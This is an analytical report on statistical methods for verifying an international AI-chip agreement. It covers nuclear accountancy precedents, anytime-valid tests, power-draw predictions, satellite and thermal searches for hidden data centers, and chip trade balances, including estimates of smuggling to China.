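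Statisticians disagreed from the start about how to detect slow losses. Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin (2012), in *Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards Subsystems*, recount that Avenhaus and Jaech objected in 1981 to the idea that more frequent material balances are always better. If a thief spreads a loss over the year in the way that is hardest to detect, the best test is one cumulative sum at the end, and testing more often lowers the chance of detection. Barry Jones, of British Nuclear Fuels, responded in the 1980s by running two of Page's tests side by side, one tuned for abrupt losses and one for slow ones. In *Near Real Time Materials Accountancy at BNFL*, he called the new approach "vastly superior" to conventional accounting, including at controlling slow losses. His employer used the approach, however, and the later simulations support his claim more clearly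 for abrupt losses than for slow ones.

In one set of simulations from 2012, inspectors combined the material balances with frequent readings from individual tanks, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm every 30 days. When a thief took about 3% of a month's throughput from one tank, the combined data detected the theft 85% of the time, compared with 50% for the balances alone. But when the thief took a larger amount spread over all the tanks, the combined data detected it only 32% of the time, compared with 95% for the balances alone. The extra readings added noise, so the alarm threshold had to rise to keep false alarms down. A chip inspectorate that ran a separate test for every building would have the same weakness if a state took a few chips from each.

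Frequent testing also can't correct a bias. Avenhaus (1987) showed in *On the Effect of Systematic Errors in Near Real Time Accountancy* that when inspectors don't know how large their systematic errors are, the average time to an alarm can grow without limit. A replica that always fools the inspectors' equipment would have a similar effect on chip checks. Frey, Bakel and colleagues conclude in *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring* that even the most optimistic methods have a low chance of detecting an 8 kg loss at a plant as large as Rokkasho in Japan.

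The best-known real loss was an accidental leak at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England. A pipe began leaking in 2004 and broke completely around January 2005. By April, 83,000 litres of liquid had collected on the floor of a sealed cell. According to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*, the liquid contained around 160 kg of plutonium, twenty times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg.

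The accounts had shown signs of the leak earlier. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) describes a small deviation in July and August 2004, which didn't worry the safeguards staff, and a large one in March 2005, which they attributed to a calculation error. Staff at every level thought a loss that big was impossible. A gauge meant to warn of leaks had also produced over 100 spurious alarms in nine months, and operators had investigated two. In Bayesian terms, the staff's prior was so close to zero that no realistic evidence could move it, and each alarm was weak evidence because their instruments had a high false-alarm rate. A government that set h to zero because it assumed a friendly state would never cheat would risk the same mistake as the staff made with their prior.

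### Looking at the results again and again

Repeating an ordinary significance test raises the chance of a false alarm. An honest state has at most a 5% chance of failing a single test with a 5% error rate. But if inspectors test each six-monthly round separately at exactly 5%, an honest state has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years.

Pooling the results doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that after each round of 300, inspectors add up all the discrepancies so far and raise the alarm if an honest state, with an innocent discrepancy rate of 0.1%, would produce at least that many less than 5% of the time. Each test, taken by itself, has a less than 4% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm over ten rounds is about 10%. If the inspections went on forever, a false alarm would become certain.

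Statisticians have recently developed tests that keep their promise however often anyone looks. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain them through betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the state is honest. After each clean check the gambler's money is multiplied by 0.989/0.999, a loss of about 1%, and after each discrepancy it is multiplied by 11. If the state is honest, with an innocent rate of 0.1%, the average multiplier is

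0.999 × (0.989/0.999) + 0.001 × 11 = 0.989 + 0.011 = 1

The game is therefore fair, and no strategy for when to quit can give the gambler an average of more than $1. A gambler who reaches $20 has either been very lucky or is right that the state isn't honest. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. Inspectors can therefore look at the gambler's total after every spot check, for as long as they like. If they raise the alarm only at $20, the chance that they ever accuse an honest state is at most 5%.

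The gambler's money is an e-value. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) gives the formal requirement that its average be at most 1 if the state is honest, whatever rule decides when to stop. Here the e-value is the likelihood ratio used in Wald's test. The guarantee also covers any honest state with an innocent rate below 0.1%, because the gambler then loses money on average. It fails for rates above 0.1%, so inspectors should base their bets on the highest innocent rate they consider plausible.

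This gambler has the same trouble with a late diversion as Wald's test, because years of clean checks leave almost nothing to bet with. The gambler could instead split the dollar into 20 stakes of five cents and open a new one at each six-monthly round for ten years. A single stake must then grow 400-fold to bring the total to $20, which takes three discrepancies in quick succession instead of two. In return, an honest state has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole ten years. With Page's test, set to give one false alarm in 20 years on average, that chance would be nearly 40%. Inspectors who could investigate false alarms quietly and cheaply would probably prefer Page's test, because it reacts sooner. If every alarm caused a diplomatic crisis, the split stakes would make more sense.

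With Bayesian updating, the posterior depends on the prior and on what the inspectors found, so a government that updates after every check reaches the same posterior as one that waits until the end of the round. The first government does not need to correct for having looked repeatedly. However, the method does not guarantee any limit on how often an honest state will be accused, which the state being inspected will care about a great deal.

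*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, reports that Bayes factors, the Bayesian version of the likelihood ratio, are immune to the choice of when to stop only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. Statisticians once commonly believed that they were immune in general. For spot checks, this becomes a problem when nobody knows the innocent rate. A government can average over its guesses about that rate and get a sensible posterior, but a state with messier records than that average can still face a false alarm more often than the government expects.

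## Power use and the search for hidden data centers

Spot checks don't cover chips that were never declared or the months between rounds. Power evidence can help with both gaps because AI chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. To interpret meter readings at a declared site, inspectors first need to predict how much power its listed chips should draw.

### Predicting what a declared site should draw

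The prediction is a product of four numbers:

site power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead × PUE

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the memory, fans and ordinary processors around it. The IT overhead adds networking and other computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so it accounts for cooling and electrical losses.

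Epoch AI estimates the size of a data center by multiplying the rated power of its servers by 1.14 for other IT equipment, then by the power usage effectiveness (PUE) at peak load, which it sets at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW, so a site with 100,000 H100s would need 174 MW at the lower PUE and 203 MW at the higher one.

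Real servers draw less power than their rating. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez et al., 2025) combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data and found that even heavy training used no more than 76% of the rating on average. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a measured average of 7.3 kW per server, which would lower the predictions for the same site to 125 and 146 MW. Two careful analysts could therefore start from the same accurate list of chips and predict power use that differs by more than 60%.

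All these figures imply more than the 1 kW per chip in the running example, so 1 kW is low for a list made up entirely of H100s. Newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's GB200 delivers twice the performance per watt of the H100, so a mixed inventory could average about 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

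### Where the errors come from

Server power is the largest source of error if inspectors rely on the manufacturer's rating. Newkirk and colleagues found that estimates based on the rating were off by 27–37%, while a model calibrated on measurements and on the amount of computation was off by 11.4% on average. If the errors are normally distributed, that average error corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14%.

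Operators also choose how much power each chip may draw. Ardestani and colleagues describe a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 GB200 chips, each of which can draw up to 1,200 watts. Meta's engineers calculated that the site would do the most work if each chip were limited to 80% of that, because a fixed power supply could then feed more chips. An inspector who assumed the full 1,200 watts would overestimate a busy chip's power draw by a quarter. Meta also lowers the limit while the site is running if part of the electrical system approaches its capacity, and the lower limit applies to every chip fed by that part.

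Utilization depends on what the owner is using the chips for at the time. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* models a training site as a constant load with 8% random variation from hour to hour, and calls this an idealization. The load at a site that answers users' questions would probably vary much more, because demand falls when users are asleep.

Cooling needs change with the weather. Meta planned for cooling and other mechanical systems to take 10% of each main switchboard's supply, but in summer the load briefly exceeded the plan. If a load that made up 10% of a site's power varied by a third between seasons, the site's total draw would change by about 3%, three times the effect of removing 1% of the chips. Average PUE also differs widely between operators. Google's was 1.09 in 2025, while Epoch cites an industry average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more.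 Inspectors could avoid most of this error by metering the computing equipment separately.

Meter accuracy is the smallest problem. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a laboratory meter accurate to 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of its range. Readings from the site's own equipment are less reliable. Meta found that the power supplies in its racks consistently overstate consumption, so it corrects their readings with sensors on the panels that feed groups of racks. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) compared the built-in sensors of more than 70 Nvidia GPUs with an external meter and proposed a way to get accurate readings from them. An inspector would still want a separate meter, because the owner's software could alter the built-in sensors' readings.

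### What a matching reading is worth

Let σ be the standard deviation of the gap between reading and prediction, as a share of the prediction. At an honest site, the gap averages zero. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and nothing replaces their load, the reading should be lower by a fraction f. With normally distributed errors, a gap of r has the likelihood ratio

exp(−(r + f)²/2σ²) ÷ exp(−r²/2σ²)

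When the reading matches the prediction exactly, r is zero and the ratio becomes

likelihood ratio = exp(−f²/2σ²)

| Share of chips missing | σ = 14% | σ = 3% | σ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 3% | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.004 | practically 0 |

The 14% column uses the accuracy of Newkirk and colleagues' calibrated model. Nobody has demonstrated 3% or 1% accuracy on a declared inventory. To get that close, inspectors would probably need a separate meter for computing equipment, knowledge of the power limits and workload, and measurements from the same site.

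For the imaginary state, with 1% of its chips possibly missing, a matching power reading lowers the probability of diversion from 10% to 9.5% if σ is 3%, and to 6.3% if σ is 1%. Either result is much weaker evidence than 300 clean spot checks. Suppose the state's million chips are split equally among ten sites. If it took all 10,000 missing chips from one site, that site's power draw would fall by 10%, and a matching reading there would be strong evidence against the diversion even with σ at 3%. If it took 1,000 chips from each site, ten matching readings would have a combined likelihood ratio of 0.57 if the sites' errors were independent, and 0.95 if one shared error affected them all.

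By the same formula, if a state hid undeclared chips inside a declared data center, the reading would be too high by a similar amount, so a match is also evidence against that.

The very small numbers in the table depend on assuming that errors follow a normal curve, which makes large errors almost impossible, but real sites have outages, repairs and jobs that end early. By the formula, a reading 10% below the prediction favors diversion by about 260 to 1 when f is 10% and σ is 3%. If honest sites have a drop like that in one reading out of 20, the ratio can't exceed 20. Inspectors would need records from honest sites to know how often such drops happen.

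### More readings, same bias

Inspectors could record the power every hour for a year. This would remove nearly all of the random error but leave any systematic error, meaning one that is the same in every reading. If n readings each have an independent random error, the total error is

σ = √(systematic² + random²/n)

With a systematic error of 3% and a random error of 8% per hour, σ is 3.4% after one day, 3.1% after a week and 3.0% after a year. A year of readings that matched on average would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 for 1% of chips missing. Wrong assumptions about the power limit, the IT overhead or the PUE produce systematic errors.

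Comparing a site with its own past helps more. If inspectors have counted the chips thoroughly once and measured the power draw at the same time, they can use that reading to predict later draw, and any constant error cancels out. They could also compare similar buildings on the same day. Meta's site has five buildings of about 30 MW each, and hot weather would affect them all. But a baseline can't reveal chips that were missing when inspectors took it, and it becomes less useful if the owner changes workloads, replaces hardware or adjusts power limits. Comparisons between buildings are imperfect too. Meta found considerable imbalances between parts of its site even when similar racks ran identical, steady work, because each part had a different mix of other equipment.

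### Loads that replace the missing chips

A state could remove chips without changing a data center's power use by running electric heaters, old servers or cryptocurrency mining machines in their place. Replacing 10 MW around the clock at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $9 million a year, to hide the removal of chips worth over $300 million. A thermal camera would not reveal the change either, since the heaters' heat would leave through the same cooling system.

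An operator might not need any extra equipment to hide the drop in power use when chips are removed. At Meta's site, total power is about 1.8 kW per chip. If 1% of the chips disappeared, the others would each have to draw about 18 watts more to compensate, and at the 80% limit each has 240 watts to spare. Filler work would not necessarily be suspicious, because operators run dummy computation to smooth out swings in power, as Ardestani and colleagues also describe.

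If q is the chance that a diverting state replaces the load, the likelihood ratio of a matching reading becomes

q + (1 − q) × exp(−f²/2σ²)

With q at 50%, even the 0.004 in the table rises to 0.50, and the probability of diversion falls only from 10% to 5.3%. A better meter doesn't help, because the ratio can never fall below q. Any treaty member would know about the meter, so its q would be near 1 and its power readings would be close to useless as evidence against removal. The readings would still catch a state that was careless, or that had to remove chips too quickly to arrange a substitute.

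Inspectors could make substitution harder by requesting a full-load test. At short notice, the site would idle all its chips and then run a program chosen by the inspectors on every chip at the maximum power limit. This has three advantages:

- The inspectors know the workload and the power limit, so they no longer have to guess the utilization.
- The remaining chips have no spare power with which to cover for missing ones.
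- The rise from idle to full load cancels any constant load, including a heater that runs all the time.

The state could still switch on heaters when the test began. To rule that out, the program would have to produce answers that the inspectors could check, by a deadline that only the declared number of chips could meet. The site would also have to disconnect from outside networks during the test, or chips in a hidden site could do the missing share of the work. The test would then measure computing capacity, with the power reading as a supporting check. Because chips vary in speed, the test would have trouble detecting a 1% shortfall. Each hour of testing would also take a million chip-hours away from the imaginary state's ordinary work.

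In a cheaper variation, the chips would pulse together. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, and their power dips by about 30% roughly once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explains that the signal from N synchronized chips should grow in proportion to N, while the fluctuations of independent chips grow only with the square root of N. With 10,000 chips, the synchronized signal gains a factor of 100 over the background. Heaters used to imitate chips would have to follow the same rhythm to pass. However, the paper used synthetic data, and nobody has checked the method against power readings from a real facility. A large battery between the meter and the chips could also flatten the pulses.

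### Measuring a data center from above

Inspectors can't read the power meter at a site they don't know about, so a government has to find hidden data centers first. Epoch AI has the most detailed public method for studying data centers from the outside. It finds candidates through company announcements, news, social media and its earlier databases, and occasionally while examining the land around a known site. It then checks satellite images for cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

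Next, Epoch estimates a data center's power from its cooling equipment. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products estimates cooling capacity from these details. Dividing by a factor for heat from other sources gives the power of the computing equipment, and dividing that by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips. For one Google building in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two fans each, the estimate was 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of computing equipment.

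The specifications imply that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure, though Epoch had tuned the model partly on those same figures. Epoch's own analysis suggests that an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Mistaking the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch's cooling-tower model gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for the building, and the equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

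Errors of this size make the method unsuitable for checking whether a declared site has lost some chips. An error within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases corresponds to a σ of about 26%, so an estimate that matches the declaration is almost as likely with a tenth of the chips missing as with none missing (a likelihood ratio of 0.93). A state could also remove chips and leave the chillers in place. The method is better at exposing a site that is much larger than its owner declared. If a state reported 50 MW of chips at a site with 150 MW of cooling, inspectors would have good reason to ask what the extra cooling was for.

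The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, reached a similar judgment about ordinary satellite photographs. Epoch's estimate for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. The images were more useful for checking claims about construction. In April 2025, the builder of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. A photograph from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not appear to be nearing completion until around August.

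FAS considers this kind of imagery poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because many of the buildings look too generic and smaller ones may occupy existing offices or factories. It says automated detection is still mostly a concept. Some large sites are hard to recognize even when their address is known. Epoch notes that the standard Amazon data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside, although it expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power per rack.

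### How small a site can hide

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory examined how detection changes as sites shrink. Their evidence on satellite images comes partly from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier detected every data center in its sample with a power capacity above 10 MW and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

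A test that small leaves the true detection rates uncertain. At 95% confidence, even a classifier that found 20 out of 20 large sites could have a true miss rate of up to 14%, and one that missed four out of four small sites could still have a true detection rate of about 50% for them. The sample also consisted of known data centers that nobody had tried to disguise.

Koopmanschap and Barten's physical reasoning also suggests that a 10 MW site would be easier to spot than a smaller one. It would hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, with large chillers or an array of cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array on a small building would stand out. A 1 MW site would probably use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and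 supermarkets. A 100 kW site would fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate draw | Without concealment | With active concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Inspectors can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings | Harder still |
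| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign outside | No distinctive sign outside |

They present the 10,000 figure as evidence that detection is possible at that size. It does not set a lower limit, because it rests on one open-source analysis and intelligence agencies may do better. They also say the effect of deliberate concealment is very uncertain.

The running example's 10,000 undeclared chips might be visible in one undisguised building, but would probably blend in if split among ten buildings of 1,000. Scher and Thiergart expect improvements in distributed training, in which computers at several locations work on one model, to let many data centers act as one. They would rely on tracking chips instead.

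### Utility records and heat

Electricity records could narrow the search for hidden data centers, because a data center draws a lot of power day and night with little variation, unlike an office or a shop. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that governments could get grid data through espionage or install devices that measure grid activity.

A utility can easily notice a 10 MW load, but it is hard to tell what the load is. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size, which is probably an undercount. US statisticians have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, and smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run continuously. At 1 MW the candidates include cold-storage warehouses and large hotels, and at 100 kW there are millions of customers of similar size in the United States alone.

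A state could avoid the grid by generating its own power, but gas turbines stand outdoors and have exhaust stacks, which makes them visible from the air. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at Colossus, where the company had sought permits for 15. It began removing the extra ones after public complaints. Imagery and power records are probably less independent than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest when a competent state is hiding the site. They say a site that escapes one might show up in the other, but a data center inside a working smelter would have an innocent explanation for its power use, cooling equipment and heat, so the same disguise would defeat both methods.

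Thermal imaging, unlike an ordinary photograph, shows whether a site is running. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes it as particularly promising for concealed data centers. SatVu, a British company that sells thermal satellite images, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that it can tell when a data center starts operating from the heat of its chillers and substations. This is a vendor's claim, and it concerns sites whose location the customer already knows. SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. FAS thinks images at that resolution would probably show useful features of buildings, but it left the use of such images to future research.

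Heat is harder to detect when it spreads out before reaching the surface. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150–200 MW. They assumed that warming of less than 0.3 °C would be indistinguishable from natural variation. If the cluster were 100 meters wide and its heat mixed through 10 meters of water, a current of 0.17 meters per second would keep the warming from 200 MW below that limit, and coastal currents are usually faster. They estimated warming of about 0.7 °C or more in calm water, so a cluster would be easier to detect in a sheltered bay or lake than off the open coast.

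Listening for the cluster wouldn't help much either. Teague and colleagues estimate that a sensor would need to be within 5–20 km of it, which would usually put the sensor inside the state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce sound at the same frequencies.

Construction would be much easier to notice, because only about 20–30 ships in the world can lay the power cables that such a cluster needs, and satellites can track them. Ships would also have to return repeatedly for maintenance, because large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs. Teague and colleagues therefore expect a state to prefer an underground site or a building disguised as ordinary industry, which would be easier to build unnoticed but possibly easier to detect afterwards.

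### When a search finds nothing

Let d be the chance that a search would find a hidden site if the state had one. If the searchers can clear up every false lead, an honest state always comes out clean, and the likelihood ratio of finding nothing is

likelihood ratio = 1 − d

But the value of d depends on how the state hides its chips. Suppose a government thinks a state that never declared 10,000 chips would hide them by one of three methods. The probabilities below are assumptions. They roughly follow the order in Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, which gives no percentages.

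| Hiding method | Chance that the state chooses it | Chance that the search finds it | Chance that it is chosen and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undisguised site | 10% | 90% | 0.01 |
| One disguised site | 50% | 30% | 0.35 |
| Ten small sites | 40% | 10% | 0.36 |

The likelihood ratio is the sum of the last column, 0.72. If the government's entire 10% suspicion concerns chips that were never declared, the probability of diversion falls to 7.4%. It would have fallen to 1.1% if the government had assumed that any hidden site would look like an ordinary data center and have a 90% chance of being discovered.

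Splitting the chips between more sites doesn't always help the state, because finding any one of them exposes the scheme. The 10% in the table corresponds to a 1% chance of finding each of the ten small sites. If that chance were 5%, the search would have a 40% chance of finding at least one, and a single disguised site would be safer. Ten sites are safer only if the chance of finding each is below about 3.5%.

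A disguise that fooled analysts in January will probably fool them again in July, so repeating the same search adds little. A second search adds more if it covers a stage of construction that the first one missed. FAS says most data centers take 18–30 months from concept to operation, so half-yearly searches could cover a new site three to five times while it was being built. For a site finished before the agreement, searchers could check archived images. Neither method would help much if a state moved its chips into an old factory.

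Estimates of d also tend to be too high, because researchers can only test their methods on data centers they know about. Epoch partly avoids this problem by comparing the computing capacity it has located with the total from chip sales. It estimates that it has located 46% as of December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. Much of the remainder is probably in sites that Epoch hasn't examined yet, since it concentrates on large data centers and on the United States. Still, researchers using public sources have so far located only about half of the world's AI computing capacity, even though few of its owners have any treaty to evade.

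## Production, sales and export records

A government can use trade records to work out how many chips a state should have, then compare that number with the number the state declared. Searching for hidden data centers, by contrast, requires picking out a few buildings from a great many.

### The chip balance

The material balance that nuclear accountants use for plutonium also works for the chips in a country:

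expected inventory = chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips lost to failure and scrapping

gap = expected inventory − declared inventory

An honest state's gap should be close to zero, apart from errors in the records. If a state has hidden chips it never declared, its gap should be larger by the number of those chips.

Suppose the imaginary state makes no chips of its own. Foreign makers have delivered 1,100,000 chips, of which it has re-exported 40,000 and lost 60,000 to breakdowns, so it should have 1,000,000, which is what it declares. If it had bought another 10,000 and left them off its list, the makers would have recorded 1,110,000 deliveries, and it should have 10,000 more chips than it declares.

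Production, sales and export records are the evidence aimed most directly at chips that were never declared, because the state compiles its own inventory but its suppliers keep the sales records. Comparing these records with the inventory can't detect removed chips that are still listed, or working chips that the state has written off as broken, because the comparison subtracts those as scrap.

The supply chain makes such a balance feasible. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make that memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Inspectors could therefore count new chips at a handful of plants and check the count against the memory makers' sales. Koopmanschap and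 Barten expect that secret factories will be unable to make frontier AI chips for some years.

The balance is weaker for a state with its own chipmakers, such as China, because the production figures would come from companies under that state's control. Koopmanschap and Barten would address this by halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track.

### How large the errors are

Outsiders have to estimate production. Epoch AI's *Methodology* infers Nvidia's sales from its revenue, chip prices and product mix, because Nvidia doesn't consistently publish sales by chip. For the A100, an older Nvidia chip, Epoch AI estimated sales of about 148,000 in early 2022, with a 90% range of 113,000 to 191,000, or a standard deviation of about 16%. Over twelve similar quarters, the error would shrink to about 5% if the quarterly errors were independent, but a wrong assumption about prices could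 affect all twelve. Inspectors with access to the makers' shipping records would avoid most of this error.

Customs data are a poor substitute for those records. According to World Trade Atlas, a site that analyzes trade statistics, customs codes cannot distinguish AI chips from ordinary processors and computers. The data also give values in dollars, so analysts have to assume a price to estimate the number of chips.

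Chip failures could be the largest source of error. At the observed replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a million chips bought three years ago would have lost about 13,000. At CNAS's estimate of 5% a year, they would have lost about 143,000. Unless inspectors see the dead chips, they might not be able to tell whether the suspected 10,000 chips had simply failed, because the two estimates differ by about 130,000.

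The shipping record and the inventory also have to run to the same date. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the imaginary state's stock grew that fast, it would add about 79,000 H100-equivalents in the next month. A shipping record that ran a month past the inventory would then create a gap of that size even if the state were honest.

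The table shows one set of errors that would produce a total of roughly 50,000. All of them are assumptions.

| Term in the balance | Number of chips | Assumed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries from foreign makers | 1,100,000 | 40,000 |
| Exports | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Failures and scrapping | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Mismatch in counting dates | 0 | 5,000 |

If the errors are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 49,000. Perfect export records would lower it only to about 45,000, and perfect delivery records to 29,000.

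A total of 50,000 is 5% of the declared inventory, and errors of 5% occur. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), analysts discovered in April that they had failed to subtract the cloud company Oracle's chips from the category of "Other" owners, which inflated their world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. An investigator could have mistaken that excess for hidden chips.

### What a balance that closes is worth

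Let M be the size of the hidden stock and σ the standard deviation of the balance. The formula for a matching power reading applies here too, so a balance with a gap of exactly zero has the likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = exp(−M²/2σ²)

| Hidden chips | σ = 50,000 | σ = 20,000 | σ = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.04 | practically 0 |
| 150,000 | 0.01 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

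Suppose the government assigns a 10% probability to diversion, all of it involving chips that were never declared. If σ is 50,000, a balance that closes lowers that probability to 9.8% for a suspected stock of 10,000 chips and to 0.12% for one of 150,000. A rough balance can therefore nearly rule out a hidden stock equal to 15% of the declared inventory, but it provides almost no evidence about the 10,000 chips in the running example. Inspectors would need a σ below about 4,700, less than half a percent of the inventory, to get a likelihood ratio of 0.1 for a stock that small.

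A balance that doesn't close can be just as uninformative. With σ at 50,000 chips, an honest state would show a gap of 50,000 or more about one time in six. A gap of 50,000 raises the odds of a 10,000-chip hidden stock by only a fifth. The same gap is evidence against a hidden stock of 150,000 (likelihood ratio 0.22), because a stock that large would usually leave a bigger gap.

The best way to shrink σ would be to match serial numbers instead of subtracting totals. Every chip that left a factory would have to appear in some state's inventory or among the dead chips that inspectors had seen, so inspectors could identify exactly which chips were missing. Koopmanschap and Barten would track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. If that worked, they argue, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when a state joined the agreement, because no new ones could go missing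 afterwards. Chips sold before the tracking began would be harder to account for.

### Chips that arrive through another country

A state can also avoid a gap in its own balance by buying chips through someone else. Suppose a company in a third country orders 10,000 chips and secretly sends them to the imaginary state. The makers' records show the chips in the third country, so the gap appears there, and the imaginary state's balance closes as if the state were honest.

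Smugglers already do this to get around US export controls. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that in March 2026 US authorities arrested three people accused of ordering 750 servers, worth about $170 million, and falsely certifying that the equipment was not going to China. The maker's record of such a sale would correctly identify the first buyer but would not show where the servers went next.

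Inspectors would therefore need a balance for every country that buys AI chips, including those outside the agreement. A single balance for the whole world could in principle reveal the missing chips, but a 5% error on a world total of 20 million could hide a million of them.

### How many chips public records can trace

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

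Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the computing capacity it tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An inspectorate could cover most of the world's capacity by examining these five companies' records, but a hidden stock would more likely come from the remaining 29%.

Epoch assigns chips to owners using company statements, financial disclosures and analysts' estimates, but verifying a treaty would require knowing which country the chips are in. A chip that belongs to Microsoft could be in any of dozens of countries. In October 2026 Epoch released a tool that uses customs records to estimate each country's share. These estimates are closer to what is needed for a chip balance, but they are subject to the same problems with customs codes.

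### Estimates of smuggling

Smuggled chips are the part of the import term that no official record contains. The published estimates all concern China.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | Computing capacity smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
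| Epoch AI | Computing capacity smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

CNAS's evidence included a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock figures that some sellers gave averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for individual cards, implying a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

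Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods. One multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells, giving about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The other adds up alleged diversions, discounts the total for allegations that may be false, and scales it up for undetected cases, giving about 530,000. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed (a Singaporean company discussed below), account for almost 90% of the alleged total.

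The three estimates have overlapping ranges, but they share much of their evidence, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch's vendor method follows the CNAS model. The other half of Epoch's estimate depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch puts at 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. Epoch based that partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also found diverted chips in open records. It said its count almost certainly understated the true number, because it covered only six months and only chips named in the documents.

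If China joined an agreement today, the uncertainty in Epoch's estimate alone would create an error of about 400,000 H100-equivalents in the balance of its chips. A balance that matched China's declaration would therefore be 0.93 times as likely if China had a hidden stock of 150,000 as if it had none. For a hidden stock of 10,000, the match would be practically as likely as with none.

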